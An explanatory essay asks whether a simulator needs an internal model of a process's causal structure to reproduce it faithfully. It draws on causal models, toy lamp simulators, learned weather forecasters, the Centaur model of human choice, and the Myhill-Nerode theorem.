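# Whether simulating a process requires an internal model of its causal structure

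## What it means to reproduce a process and to model it

A simulation reproduces the behaviour of some process, such as the weather, a chess game or a lamp. People judge a simulation by comparing its outputs with what the process does, or by looking inside to check whether it works the way the process works. When a programmer writes the supposed mechanism into a program by hand, both checks start from the same known design. Engineers instead train a neural network on examples of what a process does, without writing in a mechanism, so its outputs can be excellent while its inner workings remain obscure. This raises a question, shared by machine learning and the philosophy of science, about whether a system can simulate a process faithfully without an internal model of it. An internal model is a representation inside the system that corresponds to the process's state or rules and that the system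 uses to produce its outputs.

A simulator is any system whose outputs someone compares with those of a process, however the system works internally. A simulator's fidelity is how closely the outputs match over a stated set of inputs and conditions.

### Processes, rules and interventions

Philosophers and statisticians describe a process with a structural causal model: a set of variables, some of them set from outside, and one equation for each of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Four variables come from outside: whether the gas is connected, the position of the knob (0 to 3), whether somebody presses the igniter, and whether the meat is on. Three equations give the rest:

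- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the knob at 3 and everything else at 1, the meat comes out at 3, well done. A diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect shows which variables affect which, but it omits the rules for how they do so. The Encyclopedia uses "causal structure" only for the arrows. The rules matter just as much for a simulator, so here the term covers both.

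The equations are causal because of how they behave under intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which overrides its own equation and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. Flame is now 1 whatever the knob and igniter do, the gas level stays at 3, and the meat comes out rare. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the same idea for use on neural networks. It defines a causal model as a set of variables with their possible values and a mechanism for each variable, and a "hard" intervention as one that replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

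The input-output behaviour of a process contains much less than this. Multiplying the grill's four outside inputs together always gives the right answer about the meat. But that equation has no variable for the flame, so it cannot represent how the kerosene changes the flame.

### A lamp and three simulators of it

A smaller process makes the point easier to follow. A lamp starts off, and each press of a button switches it. Write q for its state, with q_0 = 0 for off, and let x_t be 1 if somebody presses the button at step t and 0 otherwise. The rule is

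q_t = q_(t-1) XOR x_t

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The lamp is therefore lit exactly when the number of presses so far is odd. The variable q is a state in the strict sense: it is all that anyone needs to know about the lamp's past to predict how it will respond to future presses.

Here are three simulators that report, after each of up to ten steps, whether the lamp is lit.

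- The toggle stores a single bit and flips it at each press. It carries the state forward.
- The counter keeps the list of inputs, adds up the presses afresh at every step, and reports the remainder after division by 2.
- The table has one row for each of the 2,046 possible input sequences, with the answer written beside it.

All three agree with the lamp on every sequence of up to ten steps, so a comparison of outputs over those sequences cannot tell them apart. (At step eleven the table has no row left.)

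An intervention can distinguish the toggle, the counter and the table. Suppose presses at steps 1 and 3 turn the lamp on and then off. If someone forces the lamp off at step 2 without a press, the press at step 3 turns it on instead. Similarly, if the toggle's stored bit is set to 0 at step 2, the toggle outputs "on" at step 3. Overwriting the counter's remainder at step 2 doesn't change its output at step 3, because the counter adds up its list again, gets two presses, and outputs "off". Changing the table's answer for step 2 doesn't affect its answer for step 3 either. Only the toggle has a part that corresponds to the lamp's state and affects later states in the same way.

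### Two readings of "faithful"

Whether a faithful simulation needs an internal model depends on what it must be faithful to. If being faithful to a causal structure means having parts that mirror the parts of the process, then a faithful simulator has an internal model by definition, and the only question left is whether a given simulator is faithful in this sense. Researchers can define the mirroring precisely by treating the simulator as a causal model too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, takes the dimensions of a network's internal vectors as the variables of a low-level causal model and compares them with the variables of a simpler, high-level one.

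On the other reading, a faithful simulator gives the right outputs, including when somebody intervenes on the process. This definition doesn't settle whether the simulator needs an internal model. The simulator receives the intervention as part of its input ("at step 2, somebody forces the lamp off"). The toggle needs one extra instruction. The counter can start from the last forced value and count the presses since. The table also works if it has about 1.4 million rows, to cover every ten-step mixture of presses, pauses and forced settings. So all three designs can give correct answers about a fixed list of interventions. Only further demands, for instance on the range of inputs or the size of the simulator, could imply anything about its internal structure, and proof and experiment are needed to find out which demands suffice.

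People who build simulations of societies faced this problem long before neural networks made it pressing. In *Validating Simulation Models*, Troitzsch uses three kinds of validity from the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. A model has replicative validity if it matches data its builders already have, and predictive validity if it matches data they collect afterwards. It has structural validity if it also reflects how the real system produces its behaviour.

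Troitzsch's own example of prediction without explanation is a simulation of the staff of about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate between 1950 and 1990. Most schools began with either mostly male or mostly female teachers, and by the early 1970s the staffs had become mixed. The simulation reproduced this quite well from three assumptions: men and women had equal overall chances of filling vacancies, men stayed in their jobs about twice as long, and a new woman was more likely to join a school that already had many women. But ministry officials did not assign teachers by drawing random numbers. The staffs became mixed because the schools came to teach boys and girls together, since most small towns could not afford separate schools. Troitzsch calls the result "a nice prediction (or at least retrodiction), but a poor explanation".

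That is not always a defect. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg separates a target's attributes (its static and dynamic properties) from its mechanisms, and argues that the right standard depends on what the modeller wants. A "how-possibly" model only has to reproduce the attributes, by any mechanism, while a mechanistic model must match the mechanisms as well. The table serves as well as the toggle for somebody who only wants to know whether the lamp is lit after seven presses, but somebody who expects a stranger to start forcing the lamp off has reason to prefer the toggle.

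### A definition for neural networks

Anyone can see how each of the three lamp designs works by reading its description, but a neural network can't be read this way. It is a function with many adjustable weights. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, typically applies a simple nonlinear step, and passes the results on. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or button presses. At every layer it has one list of activations per token, and it updates each list with information from the others. An ordinary transformer has no dedicated cell, like the toggle's bit, that it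 must update from one token to the next.

To say when such a system contains an internal model, or "world model" in the usual phrase of the field, one has to say how activations may stand for something. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, do this with a diagram:

```
X --f_1--> Z --f_2--> Y
^          |
α          g
|          v
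W --φ_1--> M
```

W is the world, and α is the process of observation that turns it into data X. The network maps X to outputs Y in two stages: f_1 maps the data to the activations Z at a chosen point inside the network, and f_2 maps those activations to the output. M is the candidate model, a simplified description of the world. The function φ_1 maps each state of the world to its description in M, and g maps the activations to descriptions in M. The network contains the model M if going directly from W to M gives the same result as going through the data and activations, that is, if φ_1 = g ∘ f_1 ∘ α, where ∘ means that the right-hand function is applied first. In practice, a good approximation is enough.

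Both φ_1 and g must also be simple; g could be a weighted sum of activations, for instance. Without the simplicity requirement the definition would be empty, because one could choose any g and call its output the model.

For the lamp, W is the lamp with its history of presses, X is the list of inputs, and M is the value of q. The toggle satisfies the equation directly, with its stored bit as Z. If we take the counter's running total as Z, the result depends on which functions are simple enough to serve as g. No weighted sum turns the totals 0, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 0, so under the usual linear restriction the counter has no model at that point. It does have one if g can also take remainders.

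Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude cases where the equation holds for uninteresting reasons. A model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it directly from the data. If only linear functions are allowed, the toggle's state passes, because no weighted sum of two presses gives their XOR. It fails if remainders are also allowed, because the state can then be read from the raw list by adding up the inputs and taking the remainder after division by 2. The condition also matters outside toy cases. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 one-dimensional measurements from a system with n dimensions generally contains a smooth picture of the whole system that preserves the arrangement of its states. A network trained on such measurements might seem to have discovered the hidden system when its input already contained that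 picture.

Whether the lamp's table counts as having a model depends on the exact wording of the criteria. Li and colleagues mention a table of tic-tac-toe positions as a system that it would be unhelpful to credit with a model of the game. But the lamp's table can be represented as 2,046 activations, one per row, with a 1 for the active row and 0 elsewhere. A weighted sum that gives weight 1 to every row with an odd number of presses, and 0 to the rest, then gives the lamp's state perfectly, which no weighted sum of the raw inputs could do. If the criteria are taken literally, the table has a learned model. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest repeating the test on a random recoding of the input. An equally good weighted sum still exists after the table's rows are shuffled, so the test succeeds because of g rather than because of any structure in the table.

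A model is "emergent" if no simple function could recover it from the output either. The lamp fails this condition for every simulator, because the output is the lamp's state, and any system that answers correctly must represent that state at least when it answers. The condition holds if the lamp is behind a shutter and the simulator only has to say whether light reaches the room, because a dark room could mean either that the lamp is off or that the shutter is closed.

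The last condition concerns how the model M is used. A model is "causally complete" if the output depends on the activations only through M, so that some function φ_2 satisfies φ_2 ∘ g = f_2. It is "causal" in a weaker sense if M determines only some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues cite an example of the weaker kind from Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at 0 made the network write negative text and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text, though the neuron alone did not determine the next character.

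These equations can hold by coincidence. If we add the toggle's bit to the table but let the table alone determine the answers, the bit still agrees with the answer on every real input, so φ_2 ∘ g = f_2 appears to hold. We can detect the coincidence only with activations that no real input produces, in which the bit is flipped but the active row is unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing outside the activations that ordinary data produce.

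### Four different claims

Much of the argument over internal models comes from running together four claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an observer can recover the process's state from the simulator's behaviour. This holds for all three lamp simulators, and it is compatible with any internal mechanism. A stronger claim is that the state is readable, meaning that a small function, or probe, can extract it from the activations. The system may still not use what the probe finds, as the idle bit on the table shows. In work on language models, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the representations inside a network may not be accessible for its later predictions. To show that a system uses a state, researchers have to change the state's representation and see the outputs change to match.

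Even then, the system may not represent the update rule. The counter uses its state, since its remainder at step 2 determines what it reports at that step, but the remainder has no influence on step 3. In the lamp, q_2 and x_3 together produce q_3. A simulator represents that rule only if its own state at one step helps to produce its state at the next in the same way. Li and colleagues deliberately leave this out. Their definition covers the representation of a state, and they leave the effects of actions on it to future work. A network could therefore meet all their conditions without modeling how the process moves from one state to another, which is the larger part of modeling its causal structure.

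### Behaviour or internals as the criterion

Researchers disagree about which of these claims "world model" should refer to. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a purely behavioural standard. The processes it considers are finite automata, which, like the lamp, have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A sequence model "recovers" an automaton if, from any valid beginning, it can generate exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. If the lamp's history is written as a string of presses and readings, all three simulators would meet this standard for strings that cover up to ten steps.

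Companies that build video generators can be even more permissive about what counts as a world model. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) includes "renderers", which it judges above all by visual fidelity and which do not explicitly represent three-dimensional structure. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but prove incoherent when a viewer tries to drive between them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term world model "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Under this definition, representing any one of the three is enough.

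By contrast, the three definitions that Melanie Mitchell collects from the literature in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* all place the model inside the system, and one requires it to preserve the causal structure of the environment as far as the system's tasks need it. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, likewise asks in *Language Models as World Models* (2024) whether networks trained on text build representations of the world that the text describes. But Andreas has also proposed a scale, which Mitchell recounts, running from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. The scale ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, which is again a test of behaviour, though a more demanding one than prediction. An orrery shows where the planets will be tomorrow, but only the simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's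 orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier.

Compatible results can seem to contradict each other when they use different criteria. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers an automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exactly right, meaning that it gives some probability to every valid next token and none to any other. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), reviewing experiments that include theirs, concludes that perfect next-token prediction "does not imply perfect internal models". This conclusion concerns a model's internals, whereas the theorem concerns only sequences and would be satisfied by a table that produced the right ones. The navigation experiment cited in the review also involved nearly perfect predictions, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

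## How closely a simulation can match its process

Even people who judge a simulator only by its outputs must decide which outputs to compare and under what conditions. A simulator can do well under some conditions and badly under others, so fidelity comes in grades. The table lists five grades, with a usual measure for each. The last row mentions inner variables, which the process's own rules normally produce, such as the flame in the gas grill.

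| Grade | Conditions of the comparison | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Inputs like those in training, in the same proportions | Mean error, or the average log-probability the simulator gave to what happened |
| Exhaustive | Every allowed input | Largest error |
| Shifted | A stated kind of input that was rare or absent in training | Error on that kind of input alone |
| Free-running | The simulator takes its own earlier outputs as input | Time until the error passes a threshold |
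| Interventional | Somebody sets an inner variable from outside | Error in what follows, for each intervention |

Suppose a simulator reports whether the lamp is lit after ten steps, and is right on all 1,024 possible sequences except the one with a press at every step. If people press at random, it is right 99.9 percent of the time, but if someone presses at every step, it is always wrong. A simulator that is right on all 1,024 sequences would avoid this failure, but it could still be wrong after an eleventh step.

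Developers usually train and score a simulator one step at a time, with the true past supplied, so its score does not measure free-running agreement, in which it works from its own earlier outputs. Suppose a simulator receives the lamp's last reading and the latest press, and errs at random on 1 percent of steps. With true readings, it is right 99 percent of the time. If it uses its own last answer instead, one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error reverses the first. Its chance of being right after n steps is (1 + 0.98^n)/2, which falls to 68 percent by step 50.

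For random and chaotic processes, a standard of accuracy must also specify whether the simulator should match a particular trajectory or only the statistics of many trajectories. A simulator that tosses its own fair coin agrees with a real fair coin half the time on average, as does one that always answers "heads", but only the first reproduces the real coin's statistics. In a chaotic process such as the weather, small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no more accurate than picking a random day from the same season. Researchers therefore judge climate simulations on averages, variability and the frequency of extremes.

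### Why matching the data does not settle interventions

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y copy X with probability 0.9. Both are 1 with probability 0.45, both are 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05. If Y is instead the fair coin and X copies it with probability 0.9, the four probabilities are the same, so no number of recorded tosses can distinguish the two arrangements. But if somebody sets X to 1, then P(Y=1) is 0.9 when X causes Y, and 0.5 when Y causes X.

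Knowing that X comes first doesn't solve the problem. There might be a hidden fair coin that X copies exactly and Y copies with probability 0.9. The joint distribution is unchanged, and setting X to 1 again leaves P(Y=1) at 0.5. Anyone who trains a forecasting model on incomplete records faces the same problem, because they know the order of events but may be missing some of the causes.

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard prove a general result of this kind in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about a process into three layers. Layer 1 covers what an observer will see, layer 2 covers what happens after an intervention, and layer 3 covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment.

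In one of their examples, patient records show that 74 percent of those who took a drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't. But if doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if they gave it to nobody. The records are misleading because doctors mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that, in this population, only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have. A simulator could generate flawless patient records, but someone who treated its layer 1 probabilities as the effects of the drug would wrongly conclude that the drug improves survival.

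A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one, for a given process, if every causal model that agrees with the process on the lower layer also agrees on the higher. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses. To define "almost every", Bareinboim and colleagues group together models that give the same answers at layer 3, and represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which any collapse occurs have total volume zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of showing a collapse. Layer 3 can still collapse to layer 2, for example when X is a fair coin and Y is an exact copy of it, in which case the answers at layers 1 and 2 fix every counterfactual. But layer 2 never collapses to layer 1, because for every model there is another with the same observed distribution and different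 responses to intervention.

Whether a set has volume zero depends on how one assigns volume. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the result that avoids this choice. The models in which layer 3 collapses to layer 2 form a "meager" set, a topological notion of negligible size, and it follows that no data could ever verify statistically that a process belongs to it. Two coin models illustrate the gap between these layers. In one, Y either copies X or inverts it, depending on a hidden fair coin. In the other, Y is a fair coin that ignores X. Whatever value X is set to, Y is 1 half the time in both models. But a different X would always have changed Y in the first model and never in the second.

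The theorem limits what data can determine without further assumptions. It doesn't show that a particular simulator gets interventions wrong, since a network may arrive at the right rules because of its design or because its training data included interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because much of their field consists of showing which causal conclusions follow from additional knowledge, such as part of the causal diagram. But if a simulator was trained only on passive records, matching more such records can't establish that it responds correctly to interventions.

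### Forecast skill in learned weather models

Weather forecasting is a good field for seeing how a simulation can meet some grades without meeting others, because researchers can compare it with records of the process, simulators built from physical equations, and well-established theory about how the atmosphere responds to disturbances. A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and returns its predicted state, usually 6 to 24 hours later. Developers train it on about 40 years of data, typically from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For longer forecasts, they feed its outputs back in as inputs.

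Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common skill measures, while using orders of magnitude less computation. A standard measure is the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted departures from normal with the actual ones. A forecast counts as skilful while this correlation stays above 0.6.

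Such scores already include some free running, and developers design models to limit the errors it causes. Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known learned models, consists of four separately trained networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A 32-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) explains that this design is meant to keep the number of steps small, because errors accumulate quickly when an imperfect model is applied repeatedly.

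### Storms stronger than any in training

Global averages contain few extreme events, so they show little about how a model handles a storm stronger than any it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained a learned model, FourCastNet, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and this cut removes nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5. It also removes a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version on a set of the same size, made by removing only weaker samples at random. They trained two other versions on data that each excluded the strong storms of one ocean basin. Including the full data set, there were five training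 sets, and they trained five networks on each.

The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hPa. The control did about as well as the version trained on everything. The version trained without strong storms had similar skill on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the tracks of the strong ones, but its predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster using it would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign of the error.

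The versions trained without only one basin's strong storms did much better in that basin, and for 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific their forecasts were about as good as those of the fully trained version. So FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. It did not generalize in the same way from strong storms outside the tropics, although their pressures are as low, probably because different physics drives them. Learning from similar events elsewhere also seems to help with other regional records. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) makes this case for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

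Sun and colleagues found another discrepancy, which also affects the fully trained version. In a real cyclone, the winds above the layer of air next to the surface approximately balance the pressure gradient. ERA5 data show this balance at all distances from the centre, but FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A model can therefore predict a storm's pressure fairly well and still get the relation between pressure and wind wrong.

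Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) also found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

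Newer models have improved on tropical cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models, which produce many possible futures rather than one, on 178 cyclones. When scored on the whole predicted distribution, the two models it classes as operational had a larger relative advantage over the leading European physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was trained on a worldwide database of historical cyclones as well as on global weather data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models. These results suggest that the right training data can make the problem rarer in practice, but they don't overturn the finding about extrapolation,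 because neither study withheld strong storms from training.

A simulation can also produce a storm that may be physically plausible but that nobody has observed, so there is no record to check it against. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly adjusted the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model until it followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower.

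### Disturbing the simulated atmosphere

Researchers can make changes in a simulator that they can't make in the real world, such as setting the humidity of the tropics to zero, and compare the results with what physics predicts. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather this way. They started with the average atmosphere for a season and subtracted the change the model would make to it in one step, so that the atmosphere stayed constant unless disturbed. They then added a local disturbance. They expected its effects to appear instantly across the globe, because nothing in the model's training had prevented this.

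The effects of a disturbance in the simulation spread outward much as theory predicts. Weak heating of 0.1 degrees per day over part of the tropics produced the expected winds nearby and, over 20 days, a train of waves reaching into higher latitudes. A trough in the jet stream over the North Pacific developed into realistic cyclones and fronts. In a test of hurricane formation, weak low-pressure systems died out, while those deeper than about 5 hPa intensified. A storm that had grown rapidly decayed when the test was repeated with the humidity set to zero.

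The most demanding experiment lowered the pressure field at one level of the atmosphere and left the air at rest. Outside the deep tropics, wind normally blows along the contours of such a field, so this combination is very unlike ordinary weather. After one hour the simulated air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the Northern Hemisphere. By six hours it was moving nearly along the contours.

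This is much better evidence about interventions than a forecast score. Still, Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively, judged most of the results qualitatively, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The humidity result is also weaker than it looks, because dry air and growing hurricanes rarely occur together in the training data, and the model could give the right answer from that association alone, as in the drug example. The experiment with air at rest is harder to explain this way.

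### Small errors and the cost of realism

Learned weather models do fail another physical test. In the atmosphere, very small disturbances grow fast at small scales and spread to larger ones. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so better measurements bring diminishing returns. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it is stronger than the usual sensitivity of chaotic systems to their starting point. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues recount, Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks this effect. In a physics-based model, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the learned model they grew slowly and at a rate that didn't depend on their size. In 2026 Selz and Craig extended the result to very different designs, including one that combines a neural network with physical equations.

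*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) ran similar tests on four recent probabilistic models. Errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models still had difficulty reproducing the rapid initial growth of very small errors.

A weather model can reproduce the butterfly effect more realistically and still forecast less well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks continuously by itself. The 24-hour network showed no butterfly effect and stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network showed rapid growth of small errors, much closer to that in a physics-based model, but stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

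The 1-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so the usual build-up of errors could explain at least part of the drop. To isolate the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simplified atmosphere called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and objective, six to predict the future and six to predict the past, and within each six they varied only how much of the system the training data contained. The forecasting network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. The one trained on all the variables, at the shortest interval, had error growth like the real system's but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. The one trained on only the slow variables, at the shortest interval, mostly kept the unrealistic behaviour,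 so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

They argue that the networks learn the average effect of small, fast processes on large, slow ones without representing the small processes themselves, so errors can't grow through them. The same simplification lets a network predict the past. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to step ERA5 weather backwards, its predictions stayed skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward network. Integrating the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information that a backward run would have to recover.

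So a simulator doesn't have to meet one grade to reach the next. Leaving out part of the process can improve a forecast of next week's large-scale weather, but it may make a simulator worse for other purposes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that learned climate models trained on simplified data can closely reproduce key statistics of the simulations behind them. But they also cite idealized models with missing variables that fail to reproduce the response to a change in outside conditions, which is largely what climate projections are about. They also caution that physics-based models are imperfect, and that disagreeing with one doesn't make a learned model wrong.

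### Centaur and human choices

Similar disputes arise in psychology, where there are no accepted equations for the process. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a simulator of people's choices. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's large language model, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices.

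Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44 on participants whose data were held out of its training. Models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. That means Centaur typically gave about 64 percent probability to the choice a participant actually made, compared with about 57 percent for the specialized models. It did better than them in all but one experiment.

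Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur under changed conditions. When a known task came with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialized model 0.61. On a gambling task with three options, a number absent from Centaur's training data, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialized model 0.98. The researchers also let Centaur run on its own choices in a two-option task where players have to learn the payoffs. It earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, a difference within the 3-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence.

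*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports much worse free-running behaviour. In a task where the better option switches partway through, Centaur predicted people's next choices better than Llama did, but in some simulated runs it never adapted to the switch. The study found a similar gap between prediction and simulation in a two-option task like the one Binz and colleagues used, so judgements of how well Centaur simulates people may depend on which features of the runs are compared. In a card-sorting task outside its training, Centaur also made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning rules that still worked. A model can predict well but simulate poorly because a person's last few choices show whether they have noticed the switch, so a model given those choices can predict the next one without having to predict when a person would notice.

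Others have found conditions under which the outputs are plainly not human. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur can retain lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and it either retains a whole list or loses all of it. O'Grady (2025) writes in a news report for *Science* that critics found superhuman reaction times.

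A more basic objection would remain even if all these outputs were humanlike. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms of thought and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind had produced them. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur performs the same task, completing a text, in all 160 experiments, so its success across them isn't evidence of a general model of the mind. The same paper accepts Centaur's predictions and holds that praising them is consistent with rejecting the larger claim.

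Binz and colleagues had already given part of an answer in the original paper. They describe a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any domain as a step towards a unified theory, and they propose using Centaur to help develop such theories. They also report that its activations predicted human brain activity better after the extra training. This shows what researchers can read from the activations, but it doesn't establish that Centaur uses that information as a brain does. Centaur's held-out scores are good evidence that it is useful for finding regularities that existing theories miss, but poor evidence that it models how people think.

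### What a claim of high fidelity must specify

Anyone who calls a simulation high-fidelity has to specify which outputs were compared, what record or reference model they were compared with, and which inputs were tested, including any unlike those in training. They also have to specify how long the simulator ran on its own outputs, whether it had to match individual trajectories or only their statistics, which variables were set from outside, how error was measured, and how much was acceptable.

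A complete claim about Pangu-Weather might read: "Starting from ERA5 data and running on its own outputs, with no intervention, the 24-hour network predicts the large-scale pressure pattern with an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.3 days." This is true even though the network doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. A claim about hurricanes in dry air would have to specify that intervention, and checking it would require a physical experiment or a trusted model to provide the right answer.

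## What matching every output requires of a simulator

The strictest test of a simulator based on outputs alone is whether it responds correctly to every possible input sequence, however long. A lookup table can't pass this test because it would need infinitely many rows. A simulator with a fixed amount of memory can pass it for some processes, but only if it groups the process's histories in a particular way. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the underlying theorem in 1957 for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. The same reasoning applies to any process that takes inputs step by step and responds by fixed rules.

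### Histories that no future input can tell apart

Two histories of a process are equivalent if the process would give the same outputs after either one, whatever inputs come next. If even one sequence of later inputs would lead to different outputs, the histories aren't equivalent. For the lamp, "press, press, press" is equivalent to "press", since both leave it lit and later presses have the same effect after either. Neither is equivalent to "press, press", which leaves it off. The lamp's histories fall into two classes, those with an even number of presses and those with an odd number.

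Histories in different classes can produce the same present output. If a second input opens and closes the shutter in the earlier lamp example, the process has four classes, one for each combination of lamp and shutter, because a closed shutter hides whether the lamp is lit only until somebody opens it. Some differences take much longer to appear. A lamp that burns out for good at its thousandth press has 1,001 classes, because each number of presses from 0 to 1,000 leaves a different number remaining before the burnout.

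These classes are the states of the smallest machine that behaves like the process. The machine only has to remember the current class, because that class and the next input determine the next class. If a process has infinitely many classes, no machine with finitely many states can match it on every input. One such process is a lamp that lights only when its two buttons have had the same number of presses.

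### Why a matching machine must contain the classes

Here a machine means a simulator that keeps a state from one input to the next. It starts in some state, each input moves it to a new one by a fixed rule, and its output depends only on its current state. Suppose such a machine matches the process's outputs after every history.

1. Take two histories, u and v, that leave the machine in the same stored state.
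2. Feed the machine the same continuation, w, after each. Its next state depends only on its stored state and the input, so it passes through the same states both times and gives the same outputs.
3. The machine's outputs are always right, so the process also gives the same outputs after u followed by w as after v followed by w.
4. This holds for every w, so u and v are equivalent.

Histories from different classes must therefore leave the machine in different stored states. If an even and an odd history left it in the same stored state, the machine would give the same output after both, but the lamp would not. So each stored state that the machine can reach belongs to exactly one class, and each class has at least one such state, which gives a map from the reachable states onto the classes. The map also respects the rule of change. If the machine is in an "odd" state and somebody presses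 the button, it must move to an "even" state.

The simulator may still have more states than the process needs. For example, a simulator of the lamp could count presses up to 3, start again at 0, and report "lit" at 1 and 3. Its states 0 and 2 map to "even", and 1 and 3 map to "odd". Overwriting a stored 1 with a 3 doesn't change any later output, but overwriting it with a 2 reverses all of them.

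If a machine of this kind gives correct outputs on every input, the process's state can be recovered from the machine's stored state, and the machine uses that state and updates it by the process's rule. But under the theorem, the map from stored states to process states need not be simple. In a neural network that stores thousands of numbers, the stored states for "odd" could be scattered among those for "even", so that no weighted sum separates them. The network would then fail the simplicity condition in Li and colleagues' definition of a world model.

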